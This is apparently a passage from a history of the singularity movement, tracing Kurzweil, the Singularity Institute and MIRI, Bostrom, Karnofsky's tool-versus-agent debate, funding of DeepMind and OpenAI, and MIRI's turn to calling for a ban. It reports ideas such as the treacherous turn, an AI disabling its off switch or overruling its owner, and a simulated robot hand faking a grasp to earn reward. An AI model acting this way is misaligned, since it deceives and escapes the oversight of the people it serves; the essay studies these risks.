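| Human-level AI | 2029 | AI outperforms most experts at many intellectual tasks, but not yet at everything people do |
| The singularity | 2045 | Still open |

Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 looks good. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) describes a special report on the singularity that the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published in 2008. Most of the contributors agreed that a computer could in principle equal a human brain, but nearly all thought this was at least centuries away. Kurzweil has also done better than Good, who guessed 1978, and Yudkowsky, who aimed for 2010.

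This is only limited support for his law, which he applied to medicine and manufacturing as well as computing. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil said it would take five to ten years. No such drug arrived in that time, and the weight-loss drugs that became popular in the 2020s work mainly by reducing appetite. Kurzweil has rated 86% of his earlier forecasts as correct or essentially correct, but independent assessors have scored his forecasts much lower.

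### Whether anyone has to steer

Kurzweil thought that almost nothing could stop the process. He argued that information technology had improved smoothly through the world wars and the Depression, and that opposition to particular technologies was like "stones in the water", with progress flowing around them. He still worried that terrorists might engineer a deadly virus, and he urged Congress to fund a system that could quickly identify a new virus and mass-produce a treatment. Like Yudkowsky, he rejected relinquishment partly because he thought a ban would drive dangerous work underground.

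Kurzweil was much less worried about AI. Asked what would protect people from a pathological AI, he answered, "a yet more intelligent AI", which raises the same problem with the second AI. His fuller answer was that AI would develop inside human society and reflect its values, so the best protection was to strengthen values such as liberty and tolerance. The Singularity Institute disagreed. Yudkowsky held that a superintelligence would care about people only if its designers had worked out how to make it care, and that living among tolerant people would not be enough.

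The merger, Kurzweil's main reason for optimism, could in principle settle this disagreement, because an AI that is part of a person need not have goals of its own. But he expected human-level machines in 2029 and expected artificial thinking to predominate in people only in the 2030s. For several years, therefore, separate machines would be at least as capable as people and improving quickly. That gap looks longer now than it did in 2005, because AI has roughly kept to his schedule while the tiny robots meant to connect it to the brain have not.

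Both sides thought superintelligence was probably coming, but only Kurzweil thought it would probably go well without a special theory of how to design it. People who heard about "the singularity" from one side could easily assume the other agreed.

### The Summits and Peter Thiel's money

The institute started the Singularity Summit with Kurzweil and the investor and PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Stanford University hosted the first one in May 2006, and the *San Francisco Chronicle* called it a coming-out party for transhumanism. The institute held a summit every year until 2012, in the San Francisco Bay Area or New York, to discuss the future of AI, including its risks.

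The organisers invited sceptics as well as believers. The 2006 speakers included Bostrom, Drexler and More, but also Douglas Hofstadter, an AI researcher who doubted Kurzweil's forecasts, and Bill McKibben, an environmentalist who had written against re-engineering human beings. In 2007 Omohundro spoke alongside the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Chalmers gave a talk in 2009 that became his paper on the singularity. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were about to found DeepMind, spoke in 2010 and met Thiel through the Summit. By 2012 the programme included the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker, who were well known for work mostly unrelated to AI.

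In 1999 Yudkowsky hoped to make his project the favourite charity of Silicon Valley's millionaires, and Thiel came closest to fulfilling that hope. James Hughes, a sociologist who had run the World Transhumanist Association, called Thiel the institute's principal backer. Thiel also funded research on ageing and a plan to build floating cities beyond the control of any state. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, complained that libertarians and singularitarians had pushed the left off the association's board in 2009, and that Thiel's money had then helped them dominate transhumanism. Hughes was a leader of the left-wing side, and he did not show that Thiel's politics affected the institute's research.

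In 2009 Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, who ran a foundation that awarded prizes for new technology, launched Singularity University on a NASA campus in California, with Google among its backers. It offered a nine-week course for graduates and a ten-day course for executives, on subjects from biotechnology to finance, and used Kurzweil's books as textbooks. Geraci reports that more than 1,200 people applied for the first 40 graduate places. Diamandis said the executives would learn how new technologies might transform their companies in the next five to ten years.

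In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit, its web address and the name "Singularity Institute" to Singularity University. The following month the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. It said it had agreed to the change to avoid confusion between the two organisations. The new name also dropped the word "Singularity", which most people now associated with Kurzweil, and described the research the institute wanted to do.

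### "The rapture of the nerds"

Many evangelical Christians in the United States believe in the Rapture, when God will suddenly lift the faithful out of the world and give them immortal bodies. Since the 1990s people had mocked the singularity as the "rapture of the nerds". In 2012 Cory Doctorow, who had spoken at the first Summit, and Charles Stross used the phrase as the title of a comic novel.

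In May 2011, shortly before a widely publicised date for the Second Coming, First Things' *The Rapture and the Singularity Have Much in Common* compared the two point by point. It argued, for example, that believers in each expect the event at a particular time and have faith in something they have not seen. Some singularity enthusiasts invited the comparison. A Facebook group called Singularity 2045 asked its members to send people messages about the singularity at 20:45 on the first day of every month, in the belief that greater awareness would make it happen sooner.

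Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a more careful case. He calls the ideas of Moravec, Kurzweil and several similar writers "Apocalyptic AI". In ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, good people suffer in a corrupt world, but God will soon defeat evil, establish a new kingdom and give the righteous glorified bodies. Geraci finds the same structure in the books on AI, where slow, mortal bodies hold human minds back, evolution will soon free those minds, and people will live forever as software in a virtual world. Moravec and Kurzweil also expect machines to resurrect the dead by simulating them in enough detail. In these books, the law of accelerating returns guarantees the ending, as God's plan does in the apocalypses.

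Geraci thinks Western writers developed these hopes because apocalyptic religion is widespread in their culture. He compares them with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when companies first installed robots in factories, and where the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. The contrast suggests that religion affects what people hope for from machines, but comparing two cultures cannot show how much. Kurzweil's parents had fled the Holocaust and sent him to a Unitarian church, where the children studied a different religion every six months. He says he grew up revering human creativity, but he also describes evolution as "a spiritual process" that moves towards the qualities people attribute to God.

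Hughes also saw religious patterns, but different ones in Kurzweil and in Yudkowsky's institute. He thought Kurzweil resembled believers who expect history to end happily whatever people do. He called the institute "messianic" because it wanted a small, almost monastic group to build a machine that would save humanity, which he considered magical thinking.

Most singularitarians angrily rejected such comparisons. Singularity Weblog's *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?* called them smears and described belief in the singularity as "based wholly on logic and rationality". Hughes quotes a better answer, a list that someone, presumably a singularitarian, added to Wikipedia. According to the list, the singularity would be a natural event that people cause, its outcome is uncertain and depends on what they do, and it involves no privileges for insiders and no revenge on unbelievers. Advocates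 also say that they have no creed and would change their minds if the evidence changed.

This fits Yudkowsky fairly well. He thought the outcome depended on design, and in *The Singularitarian Principles* he had put clear thinking above every creed, although the title itself suggests one. It fits Kurzweil less well, because he thought human choices would make little difference to whether or when the singularity came. It doesn't fit Moravec, who predicted that those who stayed on Earth might eventually be "eaten" by their more advanced neighbours.

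### What the comparison says about the truth

Geraci thought the religious pattern mattered whether or not the forecasts were accurate, because such ideas influence public opinion and funding. For example, Kurzweil had spoken to Congress in favour of a nanotechnology bill, and Geraci credited him and other advocates with persuading Congress to double spending on the field.

A forecast's resemblance to an old religious hope is very weak evidence against the forecast. Jewish, Christian and Buddhist prophecies all promised longer and healthier lives, and medicine has since provided some of this. We judge vaccines by whether they work, regardless of whether ancient people prayed for something like them.

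Showing that someone has a religious or emotional motive for a belief does a little more, because it makes his opinion weaker evidence. Suppose that everything else we know gives a singularity by 2045 a 10% chance, and that a man with Kurzweil's hopes would have an 80% chance of predicting one whether or not it was coming. After we hear his prediction, the chance is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.8} = 0.10,$$

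exactly what it was before. We have lost a reason to agree with him, but have gained no reason to think he is wrong. His data on computer speeds are as good or bad as they were.

The comparison is more useful for finding errors that hope might cause. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and will be 97 in 2045. He co-wrote a book on how to stay alive until medicine can stop ageing, so he had a strong motive to expect that medicine soon. His forecasts about computers have been much more accurate than his forecasts about medicine and tiny robots in the blood, the advances he needed in his lifetime. One would expect this difference if hope had affected his dates, but it could also exist because clinical trials take years and computer chips do not need them.

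Kurzweil's claim of inevitability raises a similar problem. Someone who treats every setback as an obstacle that progress will get around can keep believing in the trend whatever happens, as some believers do when a prophecy fails. But Kurzweil also gave dates and quantities, which make his theory easier to test than most prophecies, and several of them have turned out wrong.

Some of the best objections do not depend on the comparison with religion. Hughes doubted that a handful of programmers could build a machine to protect the whole world, which is a question about engineering and politics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote *The Singularity Is Far* after reading Kurzweil's book, thought superintelligent AI and eternal life were possible within a century but less likely than many enthusiasts supposed. He added that this possibility did not excuse anyone from dealing with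 war, poverty and climate change.

Hughes's *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats* (2008) warned that millennial habits of thought, whether hopeful or fearful, can lead people to overestimate or underestimate a catastrophic risk and can make them fatalistic about preventing it. Hughes wanted people to recognise these habits so that they could assess the real dangers better, and he did not think they should dismiss a danger because the people warning of it sounded like prophets.

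## How the movement fed into AI safety research and AI companies, 2005 to 2017

While Kurzweil told the public to look forward to the singularity, the Singularity Institute's more frightening account reached a smaller audience of philosophers, donors and AI developers. Some of them went on to study how to prevent the catastrophe Yudkowsky predicted, and others founded companies that tried to build superhuman AI.

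### Chalmers's paper

An invitation to speak at the institute's 2009 Summit prompted David Chalmers to write a paper on the singularity, which he published the next year. He thought it a shame that academics had mostly ignored the subject, leaving it to internet forums, popular books and the institute's workshops. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* then published 26 responses to his paper, and Chalmers answered them in a second paper.

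He set out Good's argument in steps, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to choose a step to reject. The main assumption is that a more intelligent machine is at least proportionately better at designing intelligent machines. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold gain takes

$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 1.1} \approx 48 \text{ generations.}$$

But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, they compound to only about 21%, however many generations follow. Hanson had raised a similar problem in 1998. Chalmers took it seriously, but he thought that if no explosion happened, the more likely reason would be that people or machines chose not to cause one. When he discussed this at the US Military Academy at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that the government would not block the research, because a foreign power might then succeed first.

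Chalmers referred readers to *Creating Friendly AI* for ways to give an AI good values, and said it treated most of the issues in much more depth. He considered a provably friendly AI an ideal to aim for, though he doubted that the first advanced AI would be provably friendly. He also proposed a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which the first machines would strongly dislike creating successors, so that people could study each generation before permitting the next.

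Chalmers also asked whether greater intelligence would bring better values, an old dispute in philosophy. Immanuel Kant thought a fully rational being would also be moral, in which case an intelligence explosion would also be a "morality explosion". David Hume thought a perfectly rational mind could want anything at all. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain. Yudkowsky had held something like Kant's view in the 1990s and something like Hume's by 2003.

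### Bostrom and *Superintelligence*

In 2005 Bostrom became the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied existential risks and other very long-term questions. He had argued with Yudkowsky on the Extropians' list and had advised the Singularity Institute. Oxford's name helped his group publish academic work on ideas that most professors considered strange. The university closed the group in 2024.

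In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom had already given transhumanists a reason to put reducing the risk of extinction far ahead of speed. He accepted that each year's delay in settling the galaxy would prevent an enormous number of possible lives. But the galaxy will last for billions of years, and no realistic delay would last longer than decades. If a future of one billion years is at stake, even a delay of ten million years loses only 1% of it, the same expected loss as from a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of extinction. The argument depends on counting people who would otherwise never exist. Someone who cares only about people now alive may still prefer speed, as Yudkowsky did when he counted 150,000 deaths a day.

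Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought many of the movement's arguments to a wide audience. The Singularity Institute had tried to do the same in a few pages with *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010). The paper restated the case that the danger was an AI's indifference to humans rather than rebellion against them, and warned that an unsafe AI might "actively mimic safe benevolence" until it had enough power to stop pretending. The table shows how closely Bostrom's main ideas resembled earlier ones.

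| Earlier version | Version in *Superintelligence* |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate with Hanson | An AI's rate of improvement equals the effort and skill applied to it divided by the difficulty of improving it, and may become very fast |
| Bostrom's own example of a superintelligence that makes park benches (1998) | Orthogonality: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal |
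| Yudkowsky's convergent subgoals (2001) and Omohundro's drives (2008) | Instrumental convergence: very different goals lead to similar intermediate aims, such as survival and resources |
| The 2010 warning about faked benevolence | The treacherous turn: an AI behaves well while it is weak and attacks once it is strong |
| Coherent Extrapolated Volition (2004) | One of several ways to choose a superintelligence's goal |

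Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence since the 1990s, so he was not just passing on Yudkowsky's views. The two had developed many of these ideas in the same small circle, and it is often hard to tell who influenced whom.

Some of the later criticism came from Bostrom's own institute. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher there, gave a long interview published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He doubted the "brain in a box" picture, in which a single very capable AI appears suddenly in a world much like today's. He also objected that the classic arguments treat intelligence and goals as separate, as if engineers built the mind first and chose its goal afterwards, whereas developers usually shape a system's abilities and behaviour together. This weakens any argument based on the huge number of possible goals, but training can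 still produce a goal the developers did not intend.

### Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and effective altruism

Yudkowsky thought that people might get only one attempt at building superintelligence and that most of them reasoned too badly to succeed, so he began teaching them to reason better. From the end of 2006 he wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Hanson and that Bostrom's institute sponsored. He posted almost daily for more than two years, on subjects from probability and human error to quantum mechanics and AI. In 2009 these posts, known as the Sequences, became the starting point for a new community blog, LessWrong. He also wrote a very long and popular Harry Potter story about applying scientific reasoning to magic, which attracted mathematicians and programmers who might never have read a paper on Friendly AI.

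Some of these readers became effective altruists, people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. Effective altruism also had separate origins, including the philosopher Peter Singer's arguments about poverty and GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007. Karnofsky's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, 2016) describes how the groups came together. In 2007 he met Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman, who both later worked for the Singularity Institute, and they told him about "Astronomical Waste". At the time, their circle wrote mostly about rationality and rarely about charity. In 2010 LessWrong held a contest for the best article on efficient charity, and the term "effective altruism" came into wide use in 2013.

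The singularitarians persuaded many members of the effective altruism movement, which they had not created, to take AI risk seriously. Those members later provided much of the money and staff for AI safety research.

### Karnofsky's objections

Karnofsky was among the first outsiders to examine the institute's case thoroughly. In a post for GiveWell (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at them, but that the institute was not a strong choice for donors. The following year he discussed his doubts with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the institute, in an exchange published by GiveWell (2011). Tallinn cited support from Moshe Looks, the lead developer of general AI at Google, who had told a conference that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

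In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) gave his full reasons for still not recommending the institute. He first supposed that it designed a superintelligence, wrote a seemingly airtight argument that the machine was Friendly, had a hundred of the world's best-qualified people check the argument, and switched the machine on. Even then, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. Cryptographers still find mistakes in their security proofs after decades of practice. Here, the proof might be correct but the definition of safety wrong, or the AI might misunderstand the world in some way that showed only after it had changed a great deal. He thought complex plans usually failed if nobody could test and adjust them.

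Karnofsky proposed building AI as a tool, which he considered safer than an agent. A tool would work like Google Maps, which scores many routes and displays the best one but lets the user decide whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the best-scoring action itself. Nearly all software could run as a tool, so he expected that a superhuman AI could too. Such an AI would have no reason to trick its users, and they could ask it how to build a safe agent. He complained that the institute simply assumed any advanced AI would be an agent, and that it might increase the danger by encouraging people to build agents.

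Karnofsky also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant. He thought specialised programs might change the world so much that any theory written in 2012 would be useless by the time general AI arrived. He also thought developers might make AI friendly in the course of making it work, since they already judged assistants such as Apple's Siri by how much they helped people. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet.

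He was just as critical of the organisation. It published little research for the size of its staff, and its supporters claimed to be unusually rational without having achieved much to show it. In 2009 somebody stole $118,803 from it, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He found no statement from Thiel or Kurzweil endorsing its particular views, and after watching them at the Summits he suspected that both disagreed with it. Some supporters told him that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He rejected this and pointed out that Yudkowsky did too.

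### The replies

Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, accepted many of the complaints about the organisation and said he was already working on them. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012) discussed tools and agents.

He argued that a tool sounds simple only because the description leaves out the hard parts. No program can examine every possible plan, so its suggestions depend on how it searches. Users may not understand the search or be able to check the suggestions. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. The programmers could require explanations that people understand, but they would have to define a good explanation in code, and they could get the definition wrong.

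Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks a machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that he will certainly die of it soon, and he kills himself. By the machine's measure this was an excellent answer, because it got rid of the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky concluded that designing a safe tool would need nearly the same experts as designing a safe agent.

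He also doubted that most software worked like Google Maps. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's approval, and trading programs buy shares much faster than anyone could approve the orders. Muehlhauser added that agents are more powerful, so even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh might build an agent.

Muehlhauser's argument has held up best. The public first used large language models much as Karnofsky had imagined, reading their output and deciding what to do about it. Companies then let the models run programs, browse the web and send messages, because customers wanted finished work rather than advice. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. The institute had no good answer to his reply that anyone so reckless would probably ignore Friendliness theory as well, and that society would need security measures to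 stop them.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had gone from sceptic to advocate. Much of his earlier doubt had come from the silence of experts, because he had assumed that computer scientists knew of strong arguments against the institute and were not bothering to make them. His best guess was that these arguments concerned the difference between tools and agents.

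In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. Most of their colleagues had no particular objection to the institute's arguments but were uninterested or did not want to look unserious. The reception of *Superintelligence* was a clearer test. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before publication and found its message very similar to the institute's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it received a lot of favourable attention. Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky thought the published criticisms were weak, and he saw no AI researcher make his own argument about tools. Reports from a January 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico convinced him that the experts had no hidden objections.

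He also learned more about how researchers were building AI. Reinforcement learning seemed to make it easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, produced systems whose reasoning was very hard to inspect, whereas a tool was supposed to show its users how it reached its answer.

The experts' silence was weaker evidence than Karnofsky had thought, but that did not make the Singularity Institute right. He was also spending more time with people who shared its concerns, and one of his housemates, Nick Beckstead, had worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Karnofsky acknowledged this influence but thought it was minor.

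### The money

Thiel's gift of $100,000 in February 2006 was large for an organisation with only a few staff. Much more money was available by 2016, when Open Philanthropy, then run by Karnofsky, made the risks of AI a major priority. Open Philanthropy had grown out of GiveWell and gave away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, was $500,000, which MIRI (2016) called the largest grant it had ever received. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, but decided against it after examining five of MIRI's best recent results. Most of these results concerned how a machine should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it lacks the computing power to settle. The reviewers included eight academics and four technical advisers: Paul Christiano,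 Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei.

Open Philanthropy compared MIRI's total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. Ten years later, that warning looks sound. But MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more time for discussion, whether or not MIRI had made real progress.

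Open Philanthropy gave the money partly in recognition of MIRI's earlier work. It credited MIRI with writing in depth about the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001, when few others did. It also thought MIRI had often done harm by communicating undiplomatically. Some AI researchers had become more dismissive of the problem, and others were reluctant to work on it because they did not want to be associated with MIRI.

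In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years. On its grant page, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it explained that one outstanding machine-learning researcher had reviewed MIRI's work very positively. Its advisers were still sceptical overall, but it now saw a reasonable chance that the research would prove extremely valuable. It gave a further $2,652,500 in 2019 and $7,703,750 in 2020, bringing its four grants to about $14.6 million.

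### DeepMind and OpenAI

DeepMind's founders met Thiel, their first major funder, through the 2010 Summit. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting. Business Insider, citing The New York Times, reports that at a party at Thiel's house he talked to Thiel about chess, which he knew Thiel loved, and about how the bishop and the knight have the same value but different strengths. Thiel agreed to see the founders the next day and eventually invested about $2.25 million. Tallinn's fund invested only in later rounds. In a comment on the post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he put its final share at about 1%.

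*How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) credits Yudkowsky with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders and helping to connect the company with Thiel. DeepMind took the approach that Shane Legg, another founder, had recommended to Yudkowsky in 2008, which was to build powerful AI while trying to make it reasonably safe. Google bought the company in 2014.

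According to Hagey, conversations between Thiel and Sam Altman about DeepMind's progress also helped bring about OpenAI. Altman and Elon Musk, OpenAI's best-known founders, had both encountered the warnings. In August 2014 Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Altman recommended the book on his blog and wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he told Musk in an email that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They announced OpenAI in December, with Thiel among the backers.

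In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. MIRI's leaders now regard such effects with ambivalence or regret.

Effective altruists also funded OpenAI directly. Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017, eight times as much as it gave MIRI that year, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, hoping to make the company more careful.

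### Whether the warnings sped up the race

Anyone who warns that superintelligence could destroy the world also has to explain how powerful it would be. Some listeners may accept that it would be powerful but doubt that it would be dangerous. Others may believe both and conclude that they should build it before somebody worse does. Yudkowsky reasoned that way in 2000, as did the West Point cadets in their discussion with Chalmers and Altman in his email to Musk.

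The warnings and the Summits therefore probably helped start the first well-funded companies that openly aimed at AGI. It is much less clear that they sped up the underlying science. The neural networks behind today's AI came from researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked on them for decades without help from singularitarians. In 2012 his group won an image-recognition contest so convincingly that large companies began hiring neural-network researchers. Google already had its own deep-learning team, and in 2017 its researchers invented the transformer, the design modern language models depend on. Those developments would probably have led to a race even if Thiel had never met Hassabis.

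But the race might have started later or involved fewer companies. To estimate the delay, historians would need DeepMind's early fundraising records. The introduction to Thiel made little difference if other investors had offered similar terms in 2010 or 2011, but it may have let the company start years earlier if everyone else had refused. Historians could check letters and plans from before the founders met Yudkowsky or read Bostrom to see whether they already intended to build AGI. They could also use Google's internal records to find out whether it spent more or released products sooner because of OpenAI.

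Altman's tribute is weaker evidence than any of these. He wrote it more than seven years after founding OpenAI, and he was partly teasing a critic who thought OpenAI might kill everyone. Proof that the warnings sped up AI development would also not settle whether they did more harm than good, because some of the people they persuaded joined these companies to work on safety, and the companies might have been more careless without them.

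### Safety research with other origins

Engineers and computer scientists worried about dangerous software long before the Singularity Institute existed. Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses, partly because of programming errors, and engineers still study the case. In 1994, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni asked how to apply Asimov's first law to software agents. They pointed out that an agent told to free disk space might delete valuable files, and proposed rules about what it must leave alone or put back. By the 2000s, philosophers and computer scientists were also holding conferences on machine ethics, the study of how machines might make moral decisions, but most of them discussed current or near-future machines. The institute's staff tried to interest them in more extreme cases. For example, Muehlhauser and Helm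 (2012) argued in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that human values are too complex to specify easily.

Stuart Russell contributed an important method. In 1998 he suggested that a machine could work out what people want by watching what they do, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. In 2016 he and his colleagues at Berkeley applied related ideas to the off switch. Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. It expects to gain 2 by going ahead and 0 by switching itself off. But if it lets an owner who knows the right answer decide, it expects

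$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6.$$

The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, unlike an AI that is certain of its goal, such as the theorem prover that disables its switch.

The result depends on how uncertain the robot is and how good the owner's judgment is. If the owner is wrong 30% of the time, the robot still expects a payoff of 3 from asking, but at 40% asking is no better than acting alone. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good will overrule an owner who is wrong only 5% of the time. MIRI's researchers objected that as a machine learns more about people, it becomes more confident and may stop deferring to them while it is still badly mistaken.

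Russell knew the singularitarians' ideas, but his mathematics did not come from them. In 2012 Yudkowsky noted that Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook had three and a half pages on Friendly AI and AI risk. Russell founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016 with more than $5 million from Open Philanthropy. His approach remains influential among academics, but the companies mostly took a different one.

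In June 2016 Amodei, Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". It discussed accidents in terms that other machine-learning researchers could accept and test, mostly using the example of a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, hide a mess instead of cleaning it up, try out a wet mop on an electrical socket, or use methods from a factory floor that are dangerous in an office. The paper also discussed how people could supervise a robot when they had time to check only a little of its work. Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers on the MIRI grant all co-wrote the paper, so the same people were judging the older research programme and starting a new one. Researchers still work on all these problems, especially supervision and systems that cheat to get a higher score.

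In 2017 Christiano, Legg, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how a machine could learn from human judgments a goal that nobody could easily write down. A person watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. A second program learned to give each clip a score $r$ that fitted the choices, using the formula

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}.$$

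If clip A scores one point higher than clip B, the program predicts that people will prefer it about 73% of the time. The robot then practised whatever earned high scores. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human work, it had learned to do a backflip. In another task, a simulated hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

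Other computer scientists had been training programs on human ratings for years, so the method did not originate with singularitarians. But several of the researchers who worked on it had links to the movement. Legg had spoken at the Summit, and Christiano had helped develop a mathematical theory that came out of one of the institute's workshops in November 2012, which Muehlhauser mentioned in a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2013).

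OpenAI later used human preferences to make its language models more helpful and less offensive, and in 2022 it released one of them as ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success set off an expensive race among companies, so the safety researchers may have contributed to it by making AI easier to sell. Christiano has argued that they sped up the race only a little, because companies would soon have found other ways to make their models useful.

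## The founders call for a ban while companies pursue superintelligence, 2018 to 2026

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some of the world's richest companies began competing to build superintelligence, as the Singularity Institute had set out to do in 2000. The institute, by then called MIRI, no longer wanted anyone to build it, because its leaders had lost hope that researchers would learn in time how to make it safe. In 2023 they began asking governments to stop the work.

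### MIRI loses faith in a technical solution

In 2017 MIRI began an engineering-heavy programme of safety research. Its director, Nate Soares, announced in November 2018 that MIRI would keep most new results private by default, partly to avoid helping anyone build powerful AI sooner. Two years later he wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a "Death With Dignity" strategy for MIRI, and readers argued about how much of it was a joke.

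Bourgon, MIRI's next chief executive, explained the turn to politics in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). Some of his colleagues had found the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected, and had become more pessimistic about the time left for research. They had also underestimated how seriously the public would take the danger. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI doomsday. Bourgon thought political work was "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan he knew of looked even less likely to succeed.

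In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) wrote that the new objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI told its newsletter readers that it wanted the brakes on "for a very long time". One colleague disagreed in a note to Bourgon's update, arguing that MIRI was better at research than campaigning. The colleague expected technical evidence to influence AI companies and government scientists more than philosophical arguments would influence the public.

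### "Shut it all down"

As late as 2016, Yudkowsky did not see how any law he could reasonably decree, even as king of the world, would delay AI for very long "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous". He said this in Horgan's interview for Scientific American, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He suggested "a Manhattan Project on an island somewhere", where AI researchers could work together without publishing. He also said he had stopped using the word "Singularity" because it had collected too many incompatible meanings.

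In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called in TIME for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He had declined to sign a recent open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted governments to shut down the big computing clusters, track all sales of GPUs (the chips used to train AI), and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. He wrote that they should also "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

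Some readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes. He replied two days later that he meant conventional attacks, and that the nuclear risk came from possible retaliation. He wanted the allied countries to announce in advance what they would attack, so that nobody would miscalculate. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He expected that no government would adopt the proposal and that everyone would die.

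### What happened to Nonsuppression

In 2000 Yudkowsky told singularitarians, in his principle of Nonsuppression, to leave other people's technology alone. He listed it among the principles that a singularitarian was free to reject, and he has since rejected it completely. But he kept one of his main reasons for it. In 2001 he argued against relinquishment on the grounds that a single success anywhere could change everything, so a ban in only some countries would be useless. In 2023 he concluded from the same premise that the ban has to cover countries that never agreed to it.

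Several of his other premises had changed. In 2000 he thought delay would probably mean extinction in a nanotechnology war, but his 2023 article mentions no such deadline. He had also expected his own team to solve the safety problem within a few years. By 2023 he thought it could reasonably take at least thirty years, and that researchers would have to get it right on the first critical try.

The technology had changed too. He used to warn that a lone hacker might eventually build an AI in a basement, but leading models now require enormous data centres full of chips that very few companies can make and that inspectors can count. In 2003 he had challenged Bill Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would help, and the cap on computing power is a plausible answer.

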